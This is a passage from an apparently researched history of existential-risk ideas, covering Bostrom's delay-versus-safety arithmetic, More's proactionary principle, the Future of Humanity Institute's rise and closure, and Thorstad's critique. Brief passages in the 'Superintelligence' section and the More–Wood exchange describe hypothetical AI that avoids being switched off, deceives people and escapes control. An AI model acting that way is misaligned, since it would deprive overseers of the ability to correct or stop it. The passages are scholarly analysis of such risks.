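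Once this possibility is included, a person-affecting utilitarian can lose her chance of a vast future either because humanity goes extinct or because she dies of old age first. Bostrom therefore thought that she should emphasize speed more than a total utilitarian would, and weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die while they wait. Yudkowsky's case for haste had relied on the same deaths. Bostrom returned to the question from this perspective in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by which time 170,000 people were dying each day.

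The following calculation, which is not Bostrom's, shows how far apart the two views are. Suppose that humanity is almost certain to succeed whatever it does, that a good future lasts a billion years, and that everyone who lives to see it gains so much that their present lives hardly matter. At 150,000 deaths a day, a one-year delay would mean that 0.9% of the six billion people then alive would die before seeing it.

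| | Total utilitarian | Someone who counts only the six billion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the value lost in a one-year delay | One part in a billion | 0.9% |
| Cut in risk needed to justify it | One part in a billion | 0.9 percentage points |
| Delay that cuts the risk by 0.01 points | Accept | Reject |
| Delay that cuts the risk by 2 points | Accept | Accept |

The thresholds differ by a factor of about nine million. Both fall by a quarter if humanity's chance of success is only 75%, because the people who die waiting, or the years that go to waste, might have been lost anyway. The last two rows suggest when the philosophical dispute matters. If a year's work on safety would remove two percentage points of risk, the two sides agree that waiting is worthwhile. If it would remove a hundredth of a point, the total utilitarian would still wait and the other side would not, although they accept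 the same facts.

### Where the premises came from

The paper's footnotes cite largely separate sources for its technical claims and its moral argument. Bostrom's sources for the power of future computers were Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* and a manuscript on star-sized computers by Robert Bradbury of the Extropians list. His sources for the speed of the brain were Kurzweil, Moravec and his own earlier work. He cited Vinge on the Singularity and Freitas on medical nanotechnology for the hope that people now alive might live to see the future. For the moral argument, he cited the philosopher Richard Brandt on discounting. He also thanked the moral philosophers John Broome, Roger Crisp and James Lenman for comments, along with Ćirković and Hanson.

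One can test how much depends on each premise by removing it:

| Premise | Mainly from | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Computers can run conscious minds | Transhumanism | The loss falls to over 10¹³ lives a second, but safety still comes first |
| People can settle other stars | Transhumanism and earlier writing on space | The astronomical numbers disappear, but safety still comes first |
| People alive now may live for an extremely long time | Transhumanism | The person-affecting case for speed largely disappears |
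| Additional happy lives make the world better | Total utilitarianism | Safety loses its overwhelming priority over speed |

The biological estimate shows that Bostrom's argument did not need digital minds. That estimate still assumes travel between stars, which many people also doubt, but a total utilitarian can conclude that safety matters far more than speed by counting only ordinary human beings on Earth. Parfit thought that the Earth might stay habitable for another billion years. This is the same value of T as before, so reducing risk by one percentage point still justifies a delay of ten million years. On Sagan's more modest figure of ten million years for the life of a species, it justifies a delay of 100,000 years.

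Transhumanism supplied both the argument's vast numbers and a reason to hurry. For someone who cares only about people alive today, delay is so bad because those people might otherwise live for an extremely long time. If none of them could escape ageing, those who died during a delay would have missed the distant future anyway, and their deaths would be no reason for speed. In this paper, then, the distinctively transhumanist premise about life extension favours speed, while the case for safety comes from utilitarianism together with the length of the future.

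The paper also identified who would be worse off in a comfortable but permanently human future, which Bostrom had counted as a disaster in *Existential Risks* without naming any victims. They are the people who never get to live. Ten billion people who stayed on Earth would be one part in ten trillion of the 10²³ who could live around other stars, so to a total utilitarian, a civilisation that remains happily at home has wasted almost as much as one that has died out. This argument does not help a reader with a person-affecting view, but a total utilitarian who has no wish to become posthuman can still regard permanent confinement to Earth as an existential disaster.

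Whether computers can be conscious greatly affects which futures count as a success, even though it does not affect the choice between speed and safety. If they can be conscious, and humanity fills the supercluster with 10²³ happy people but permanently bans uploading, it achieves only a thousand-trillionth of what was possible, because the same stars could have supported 10³⁸ simulated people. A consistent total utilitarian would have to call the ban a catastrophe.

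According to Cremer and Kemp, the founding approach to existential risk expects much of the future's value to come from more fulfilling posthuman lives. This fits *Transhumanist Values* better than Bostrom's 2003 calculation, in which simulated people have experiences they could not tell apart from those of people today. He based his totals on the number of such lives and did not assume that any would be better than ours.

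### The proactionary principle

Max More, the founder of extropianism, still started from the freedom to develop new technology. In February 2004 the Extropy Institute held an online conference, the Vital Progress Summit, and More based a rule for technology policy largely on its discussions. He was not replying to Bostrom. The institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) names two targets: a report on enhancement by President Bush's bioethics council and the use of the precautionary principle to turn people against biotechnology. According to a second release from the institute, the two-week programme included Kurzweil, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky and Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who hoped to defeat ageing.

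All versions of the precautionary principle permit people to restrict an activity that might cause harm before scientists have established that it does. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More quotes a 1999 version that puts the burden of proof on the people proposing an activity. He thought this led officials to imagine the worst a technology might do while ignoring the harm of going without it. A pesticide ban, for instance, might protect some people from traces of a chemical but leave others with less food. He argued that the principle, if applied consistently in the past, would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

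His proactionary principle shifts the burden of proof to anyone who wants to restrict a technology. Under it, policymakers must count the opportunities a restriction would lose, treat natural and technological dangers alike, and keep any restriction in proportion to the probable harm. They should deal with known threats before hypothetical ones and consider restrictions only when a possible harm is both severe and significantly probable.

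Bostrom and More both thought that delaying technology would mean serious losses, and Bostrom subtitled his paper "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development". They disagreed about which risks could justify a delay. Human extinction has never happened, so every possible cause of it is hypothetical in More's sense and would get lower priority than established threats to health. An extinction risk of one in ten thousand might also fail his test of significant probability, although a total utilitarian would accept a delay of at least 100,000 years to eliminate it.

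More's own rule does not consistently support putting such risks last. He told policymakers to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, and to do this by giving priority to more certain threats over less certain ones, but these instructions can conflict. A 90% chance of 100 deaths means 90 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of a billion deaths means ten million. A policymaker who deals with the more certain threat first would be choosing the measure with a much lower expected value. More also gave irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, which would favour action against extinction, but he gave immediate threats priority over distant ones, which might not.

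The deeper disagreement is about learning from mistakes. More wrote that people learn "by acting", and he preferred to handle a technology's harmful effects through compensation and repair rather than prohibit the technology. This is sensible for most technologies, because many people survive their failures and can be compensated and learn from them. Bostrom had singled out existential risks in 2002 because trial and error cannot work for them.

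The revised version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), made the procedures somewhat more careful. It calls for independent experts, open forecasting methods, someone to argue the opposite case, and a fixed date for reviewing each decision. But it did not change the burden of proof or the preference for known threats.

More accepted some kinds of caution, although his critics sometimes thought he opposed them all. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, complained that More's approach to artificial intelligence left only a choice between stopping and rushing ahead. Wood, an enthusiast for advanced technology, wanted regulators to tolerate mistakes that cause local harm but to be much stricter where a mistake could bring global ruin. More replied that his principle only "begins with a presumption favoring freedom to innovate", and that he wanted AI companies to face legal liability and product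 recalls, which would slow them down. He distrusted regulatory agencies more than regulation itself, because he expected the industries they supervise to capture them.

Wood also found a problem in how More estimated the danger. More had cited a list of eight conditions that must all hold before an AI could destroy humanity, such as that it is deceptive and that nobody can control it. If each condition has an independent 50% chance, the risk is only 0.4%. Wood answered that AI could cause a catastrophe in many separate ways, so one should add their probabilities. More conceded that this was right for the full range of AI risks and that multiplying had made him uneasy, but he thought multiplying was mostly appropriate for the one scenario he had been discussing. People who share a principle about how much risk to accept can therefore still disagree about policy because they combine probabilities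 differently.

### Fuller's complaint

The sociologist Steve Fuller used More's principle to accuse Bostrom of abandoning the spirit of transhumanism. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published his article in September 2015, after Bostrom had written a book on the dangers of superintelligent machines. Fuller found the idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because Bostrom treated risk as a threat where a transhumanist should see an opportunity. He called Bostrom's outlook "precautionary rather than proactionary". In a second article for the institute, in March 2016, Fuller wrote that worry about existential risk had turned the precautionary principle from a rule for environmental and health policy into a general view of the world.

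Fuller thought Herman Kahn had a better attitude. Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote about how to rebuild after a nuclear war that had killed a quarter or half of the world's population. Fuller wanted people to imagine that a catastrophe had already happened and to invent what the survivors would need. The inventions would be useful even if the catastrophe never came. His main example was the internet, which he said American defence planners developed so that communications would survive a nuclear attack.

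This is good advice about disasters that leave survivors. It also fits Bostrom's theory better than Fuller allowed, since a permanent collapse is an existential disaster and planning for recovery makes one less likely. But Kahn's method is useless if nobody survives. Fuller denied that this could happen. He wrote that people are not powerful enough to make a weapon that could kill everyone and are resilient enough to recover from their errors, but he offered little evidence for either claim. To defeat Bostrom's argument, he would have to show that the risk is almost zero, because a total utilitarian would accept a year's delay to remove a one in a billion chance of extinction.

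"Precautionary" also describes Bostrom only partly. The precautionary principle that More attacked concentrates on the worst case and ignores benefits, whereas Bostrom weighted both benefits and harms by their probabilities. In 2002 he had rejected general bans on technology and wanted superintelligence early because it might help against other dangers. Fuller was right, however, that the two approaches can lead to much the same conclusions. When a possible loss is as large as the one Bostrom described, even a very small probability of it outweighs almost any ordinary benefit. Fuller compared this to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation is supposed to make belief in God rational however unlikely God's existence seems. The comparison is an equally good objection to the case for speed, since Bostrom's person-affecting utilitarian might hurry for the sake of a 1% chance of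 living a billion years.

The old Extropians still disagree about whether safety should come before speed. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who says he sides with the transhumanists, reports on an online debate that January between More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky. More emphasised the danger of going without advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might save them. Yudkowsky had cited the same deaths as a reason for haste in 2001, but he now wanted the United States and China to be prepared to bomb data centres in any country that defied a treaty against building superintelligence.

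## 2005 to 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute makes the idea an academic field

Nick Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when he published *Astronomical Waste* in 2003. He had defined existential risk and argued for giving it priority, but he had no staff. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute within the faculty. It started with enough money to pay a few people for three years and stayed open for almost nineteen years.

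### The founder's money and the first staff

The money came from James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. The journalist Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Bostrom heard about the money from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. According to institute legend, Bostrom also won Martin over at a dinner by talking to him about existential risk and transhumanism. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner it was, so the story is second-hand. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for the institute.

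Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, thinks the institute would hardly have started without Martin. Academic funders like a project with a track record and an obvious home discipline, and the institute had neither. Martin believed the twenty-first century would "make or break" humanity, which is a good reason to pay for research on the century's dangers, whether or not one wants anyone to become posthuman.

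Several of the institute's senior people came from the transhumanist circles of the 1990s. Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom knew from the Extropians list, was one of the first three researchers he hired and arrived in January 2006. Eric Drexler joined in 2011. The LessWrong Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists Robin Hanson and Milan Ćirković as research associates.

Toby Ord, who is on the same list, came by a different route. He was a computer scientist turned philosopher, and according to Ough, an argument by Peter Singer changed his life. Singer argued that since most people would ruin a coat to save a child drowning in a pond, they should also be willing to spend the price of the coat on saving a child far away. Ord pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he met William MacAskill, then a graduate student, who helped him found Giving What We Can,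 a charity whose members give a tenth of their income to effective causes.

Transhumanists were therefore prominent in the institute's leadership, but they always worked alongside others, and their share of the staff fell as the institute grew. Sandberg's history does not connect later arrivals such as the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt or the AI-governance researcher Allan Dafoe with the old mailing lists. The institute also had a link to Derek Parfit, the philosopher who had compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills 100%. Bostrom and Sandberg, both Extropians, lodged in his house for a time. This is only limited evidence of his influence, since the stories that Ough collected about the house concern Parfit's tiny bedroom and a mouse that the philosophers could not catch.

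By then the transhumanist movement had its own think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes had founded in 2004. The Oxford institute therefore did not have to speak for the movement, but the two organisations still shared people and subjects. In November 2008 IEET co-sponsored a meeting on global catastrophic risks in Mountain View, California, and Sandberg gave the opening address. Hughes had attended the Oxford institute's conference on the same subject that July.

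### Human enhancement and brain emulation

Existential risk was not the institute's main subject at first. In October 2005 the institute promised on its website to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. The Oxford team studied cognitive enhancement, which means improving abilities such as memory and concentration.

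This seems to be strong evidence of transhumanist priorities, though funding was also a major reason for it. The institute had only three paid researchers besides the director, and they had to seek whatever academic grants they could get. Sandberg says they delivered what the European project required and used it to create a protected space for the questions that really interested them. They also felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, a large number for so small a staff. Some of the work had little to do with humanity's future.

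In 2006 Bostrom and Ord published the reversal test, a test for people who oppose enhancement out of attachment to the way things are. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to make human beings more intelligent, and also bad to make them less intelligent. That person must believe that our present intelligence happens to be about the best possible, and should explain why. Ord's involvement shows that people from outside the old Extropian movement also argued for enhancement.

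The institute also studied uploading, under the more sober name of whole brain emulation. It held a workshop on the subject in May 2007, and the following year Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap of the technical advances it would require. Some transhumanists hoped that uploading would let them escape death, but it was also a possible source of existential risk. In 2002, Bostrom had illustrated the type of existential risk he called a shriek with a single upload that takes over the world.

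The enhancement work was ending by about 2010. Sandberg says this was because existential risk and AI seemed more urgent, and because the academic debate about enhancement had settled into fixed positions. Neither reason involves a change of mind about enhancement. He writes that the institute never regarded the present human condition as "the only or best state of being", and that its members were generally optimistic that humanity, if it survived, could develop into "wondrous and desirable posthumanities".

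The institute's public description changed before its research did. By October 2007, while the European enhancement project was still running, the website no longer mentioned changing human beings and referred instead to technologies that "may affect the human condition in fundamental ways". A year later it did not mention technology and offered only "excellent scholarship" on big questions for humanity, a version that Sandberg calls blander. The institute was probably learning how to describe itself to a philosophy faculty, although Sandberg does not say why the wording changed.

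### The 2008 conference, book and survey

In July 2008 the institute brought together people who studied particular disasters for a four-day conference in Oxford. The Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008) lists subjects from nuclear terrorism and pandemics to supernovae and the long-term fate of the universe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university post, spoke on the same day as the law professor Jonathan Wiener and the particle physicist Michelangelo Mangano. Sandberg regards the conference as an important step in building an academic community.

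Bostrom and Ćirković launched their edited volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* on the first evening. Oxford University Press published it, with a foreword by Martin Rees. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the book's 25 experts covered natural catastrophes, nuclear war, terrorism, global warming, biological weapons, totalitarianism, nanotechnology, AI and social collapse.

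The title helped make such a wide range possible. A global catastrophic risk only has to threaten death and destruction on a global scale, so an expert on terrorism or climate could write a chapter without an opinion on humanity's potential. The drawback of the broader term is that it groups disasters humanity would survive with those that would end its future. Bostrom in 2002, and Parfit before him, had insisted on keeping these apart.

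Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the results of an informal poll of the conference participants. They asked for each person's best guess at the probability of various disasters before 2100. The medians were:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
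| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes together | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The participants thought a natural pandemic was far more likely than AI to kill a million people, but they thought AI was a hundred times more likely than a natural pandemic to cause human extinction. Their median estimates for AI killing a billion people and for AI causing extinction were the same, so they apparently expected that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone.

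Nanotechnological weapons and superintelligent AI tie for the highest extinction estimates, and neither existed in 2008. Drexler had drawn transhumanists' attention to the first danger, and Yudkowsky had done much to draw it to the second. These two risks and nanotechnology accidents make up about 60% of the sum of the separate extinction estimates. This share is rough because medians can't strictly be added and the categories overlap, since nuclear wars also count as wars.

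The 19% is an unreliable measure of expert opinion. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people answered. The participants had chosen to spend four days at a conference on catastrophe, so they probably worried about the subject more than other experts did. The published medians also leave out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If nine people wrote 5% and ten others left the question blank to mean zero, the published median would be 5%, but the true median would be zero. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned this problem and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

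The question was also narrower than Bostrom's theory, since it covered extinction but not permanent tyranny or permanent collapse. Several participants suggested a totalitarian world government when invited to name other risks.

Bostrom still used the figure in 2013, but warned that the people polled might not represent the wider community of experts. He also wrote that estimates of 10% to 20% for this century were fairly typical among those who had examined the question, though these people, too, had not reached their figures independently.

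### From "posthuman" to "technological maturity"

The warning comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which Bostrom published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2013. The paper restates the whole theory for a policy audience. Bostrom now defined an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to a premature end, or could permanently destroy most of its potential for "desirable future development". In 2002 he had mentioned potential without saying what it was potential for. He also added the word "premature", which allows for a civilisation that ends after achieving most of what it could, an outcome that need not be a catastrophe.

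The bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers of 2002 gave way to four classes with plainer names:

| 2002 | 2013 |
|---|---|
| **Bang:** intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster | **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| **Crunch:** humanity survives but never becomes posthuman | **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
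| **Shriek:** people reach only a narrow and poor form of posthumanity | **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed |
| **Whimper:** a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later ruins them |

Technological maturity means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to their feasible maximum. By replacing one term, Bostrom changed the theory more than it first appears, as three imaginary futures show.

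- People live happily on Earth for as long as it stays habitable, but never develop much better technology than ours. This was a crunch in 2002 and is permanent stagnation in 2013, so it is an existential catastrophe either way.
- People develop every feasible technology and settle the galaxy, but permanently refuse to alter their own bodies and minds. In 2002 this was a crunch. By the 2013 definitions they have reached technological maturity, and there has been a catastrophe only if the result is dismally flawed.
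- People turn themselves into brilliant, long-lived posthumans, whose technology then gets stuck for ever at a level far below what is possible. They have escaped the crunch of 2002 but not the stagnation of 2013.

The second future matters most to anyone who suspects the theory of hidden transhumanism. Under the 2002 classification that future was bad by definition, but under the 2013 version it depends on what one thinks desirable. A total utilitarian who believes that computers can be conscious will still condemn it for the simulated lives it forgoes, while someone who values human life much as it is could call it a triumph. Bostrom had therefore changed the theory's content as well as its vocabulary, by removing a transhumanist value from the categories and leaving readers to supply their own.

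He had not changed his mind about the first future. He cared about technological maturity because he thought a mature civilisation could settle space, enhance human biology and create digital minds, and so produce an enormous number of long and fulfilling lives. Readers who see nothing wrong with a modest future on Earth can still make the same objection, but they can no longer point to the word "posthuman" to support it.

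Bostrom also gave a reason for avoiding existential catastrophe that does not depend on knowing what is desirable. He argued that we may be deeply confused about what is ultimately good, so we should preserve our ability to find out and to act on what we learn. Extinction would destroy that ability. A permanent ban on enhancement would damage it by preventing later generations from changing their minds, and so would a universal, irreversible enhancement. Transhumanists and their opponents can both use this argument against anyone on either side who wants to settle the question of enhancement permanently.

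Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket, which is stable on the launch pad and in space, but not in between. Cutting its fuel consumption in mid-air will not keep it up for long, so he wanted environmentalists to think about a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state. This is the old case against relinquishment in a form that a reader of *Global Policy* might accept, and it depends on our present position being unstable.

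### A hundred million lives for a millionth of a percentage point

In 2003 Bostrom had counted the lives lost through each century of delay. Ten years later he estimated how many lives the whole future could contain, and gave three lower bounds:

- If one billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, there is room for 10¹⁸ years of human life. At about a century each, that makes 10¹⁶ lives.
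- If biological humans settle the parts of the universe they can reach, there is room for 10³⁴ years of life.
- If most future minds run on computers, there is room for 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or about 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

The smallest estimate, 10¹⁶ lives, does not include space travel, digital minds or enhancement. It is twenty times Carl Sagan's figure of 500 trillion because Bostrom assumed a much longer future. A reduction in existential risk of a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would be far too small for anyone to detect. Even on this cautious estimate, it would be worth as much as saving a hundred million people, because 10⁻⁸ of 10¹⁶ lives is 10⁸.

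Bostrom then gave the largest estimate only a 1% chance of being right. He wrote that reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. The published figure is therefore too low by a factor of ten billion, though correcting it does not change the conclusion.

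Sandberg describes one of the institute's favourite methods as using rough numbers to show that one consideration is so many orders of magnitude larger than another that even serious uncertainty cannot reverse the result. But if a conclusion holds even when an estimate is wrong by a factor of ten billion, almost no evidence could change it. The argument also assumes that we can tell whether an action raises or lowers the risk. If a project is about as likely to raise existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point as to lower it by the same amount, its expected value is close to zero however many lives are at stake. Bostrom had written in 2009 about how tiny probabilities of huge payoffs can lead to apparently irrational choices, so he knew that such calculations could go wrong.

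### Effective altruism

These numbers appealed to effective altruists, who try to find the ways of doing the most good and then put them into practice. Ord and MacAskill had built the movement in Oxford around comparisons between charities. In an early paper, Ord showed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who chooses badly can easily lose 99% of the good she might have done.

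Someone who compares charities in this way can move from malaria charities to existential risk without changing her method. Suppose a malaria charity saves a life for $5,000, so a million dollars saves 200 lives. Suppose also that she counts future people equally and accepts Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives. A million dollars spent on existential risk then does more good if it cuts the risk by more than one part in fifty trillion. She may doubt that anyone can show such an effect, but the threshold is so low that she can hardly ignore the possibility.

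Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, grew out of this combination. In the magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough traces it to Parfit, Bostrom, and the philosopher and economist John Broome. He notes that Hilary Greaves and MacAskill refer to *Astronomical Waste* in their case for longtermism. Sandberg says effective altruists in turn taught the institute to choose research topics by asking where its work would make the most difference compared with what others would do anyway.

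Most of Ord's early readers had been thinking about poverty. To make existential risk their concern, they had to accept that future people count and that expected value is the right way to compare causes. Neither premise refers to posthumans. This is the clearest case in the institute's history of people reaching its main concern from outside transhumanism, although they relied on definitions and estimates that a transhumanist had worked out. Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, appeared in March 2020.

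### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom reached a much larger public by writing about artificial intelligence. In 2009 he began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book. At the institute's first conference on AI, in January 2011, participants received an early draft and heard Demis Hassabis speak, whose company DeepMind was then new. The institute also hired researchers to work on the technical problem of making AI safe. The book, *Superintelligence*, came out in 2014 and became a bestseller.

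Two of the ideas behind the book were direct answers to the optimism of the 1990s. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent machine need not be kind. This thesis removes the basis for the trust that Yudkowsky had placed in intelligent machines in 1998, and people can accept it whatever they think of enhancement. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, machines with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and not being switched off.

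Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book. Sam Altman, who had recently taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reports that Musk gave the institute £1 million for AI research in 2015. That October, Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

Much more money followed. In the institute's first decade its main sources had been:

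| Source | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| Private donors | £0.76 million | before 2016 |

Amlin was paying for research on whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models might fail together, which was useful but only distantly related to human extinction. Then Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant alone was about three times the total in the table. According to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*, the foundation's grants came to more than $20 million by July 2022.

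With this money the institute grew to around 40 staff and set up teams on biological risks and on the governance of AI. It gave promising young researchers two-year posts in which they could explore. When Covid-19 arrived, its members built a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day, and the biosafety researcher Jan Brauner and colleagues published an influential study in *Science* on how well governments' measures had worked. Civil servants could use either one without a theory about posthuman potential. Cremer and Kemp describe existential-risk studies as a field that is still relatively small but grew considerably in these years.

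The older interests continued. In its last years the institute ran a programme on the moral status of digital minds, and Sandberg began one on how much an advanced civilisation could achieve within the laws of physics. Bostrom's next book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), asks how people would find meaning in a world where the development of superintelligence had gone well. He told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking. When he wrote *Superintelligence*, studying the dangers had seemed more urgent than describing the benefits in detail. Readers who knew him only from that book could easily have taken him for an opponent of the technology.

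### The closure

The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it said that it had met "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, and that the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg calls this a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". An administrator once counted 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Because of the limits on hiring, a large part of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent.

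The university gave a less detailed explanation. It told Ough that it had decided to close the institute after considering how best to structure its research, as it regularly does. It recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom reports a more specific reason, that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. The university investigated him in 2023 over his 1996 email, but he says it told him that the matter had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The freeze had already begun more than two years before the email became public.

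The institute was partly to blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his resignation letter of August 2021, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how others would take their messages. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the faculty wanted papers in prestigious journals, while the institute wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world".

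Most of this evidence comes from one side, because the chair of the faculty declined to be interviewed. Still, little of it suggests that Oxford was rejecting the study of existential risk or its transhumanist connections. Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, which also studied longtermist questions, had coped with the same faculty's bureaucracy, and he found it "more academically legible". Bostrom's staff were protected from ordinary academic demands, which let them work on strange questions but also left them with few friends in the faculty when they needed support.

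By then much of the research had moved elsewhere. The AI governance team had become the institute's largest before it left the university in 2021, partly to escape the faculty's rules. It continues as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Haggstrom (2024) also credits the Oxford institute with helping to inspire Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Stockholm's Mimir Center and the Massachusetts-based Future of Life Institute. After his time in Oxford, Jan Leike helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, led alignment work at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic.

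By November 2024 Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, Drexler was continuing his own work on AI strategy, and Stuart Armstrong had co-founded a company that aims to build safe AI. Sandberg had joined the Mimir Center, and in January 2026 he debated with More and Yudkowsky online, as he had on the Extropians list. Bostrom kept writing without an institute and published *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in 2026.

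## 2007 to 2026: does a vast future still favour caution?

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost by settling space late, but early on, readers began to confuse this with the loss from human extinction. In June 2007 a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog recommended Bostrom's paper as a case for preventing the extinction of intelligent life, and mentioned delay only in giving the paper's title.

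The EA Forum's entry on Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" gives later examples of its use for the loss from extinction. Carl Shulman wrote in 2012 of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid made humanity extinct, and Siebe Rozendal wrote in 2019 that extinction would itself be an astronomical waste. The entry suggests calling this loss "astronomical stakes", the title of a 2015 talk by Bostrom, and keeping "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay.

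The newer usage obscures how the original argument worked. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, describes Bostrom as comparing the billions of lives that faster technology might save with the 10²³ or more that extinction would prevent. On this description, the argument favours caution because the second number is far larger. But delay also prevents an astronomical number of lives, and the original argument favoured caution because a few years are a tiny part of a future that lasts billions of years. Evidence that the future will probably be short would therefore weaken the argument a great deal, while evidence only that fewer people will live in it would not.

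### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that people who think existential risk is high should usually expect a short future, and should therefore value survival less than they do. Many people in the field think it is high, including Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad accepts expected value and total utilitarianism for the sake of argument, so his objection applies even to someone who shares Bostrom's moral premises.

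He starts from a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value comes after extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth four centuries like ours if existential risk is 20% a century, and 999 if it is 0.1% a century.

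Now suppose that people remove a fraction f of this century's risk but leave all later centuries as dangerous as before:

- Their chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
- If they survive, they gain this century's value plus the same uncertain future as before, which is v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.
- The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv.

In this model, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only v, the value of one century, which at 20% risk raises the value of the future from 4v to 5v. The gain is so small because the people who survive face the same danger in the next century, and will probably succumb to it fairly soon.

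Thorstad's model greatly reduces Bostrom's figures. In 2013 Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point at a hundred million lives or more. If each century holds ten billion lives and carries a 20% risk, the model values the same cut at about 500 lives. In 2003 Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years to cut the risk by one percentage point. In Thorstad's model, that cut is worth a delay of only five years.

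One reply is that later centuries will be worth more than ours, because more people will live in them or because they will live better. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the value of the nth century is n, n² or n³ times the value of ours:

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% | Risk of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
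| Linear (n) | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic (n²) | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic (n³) | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

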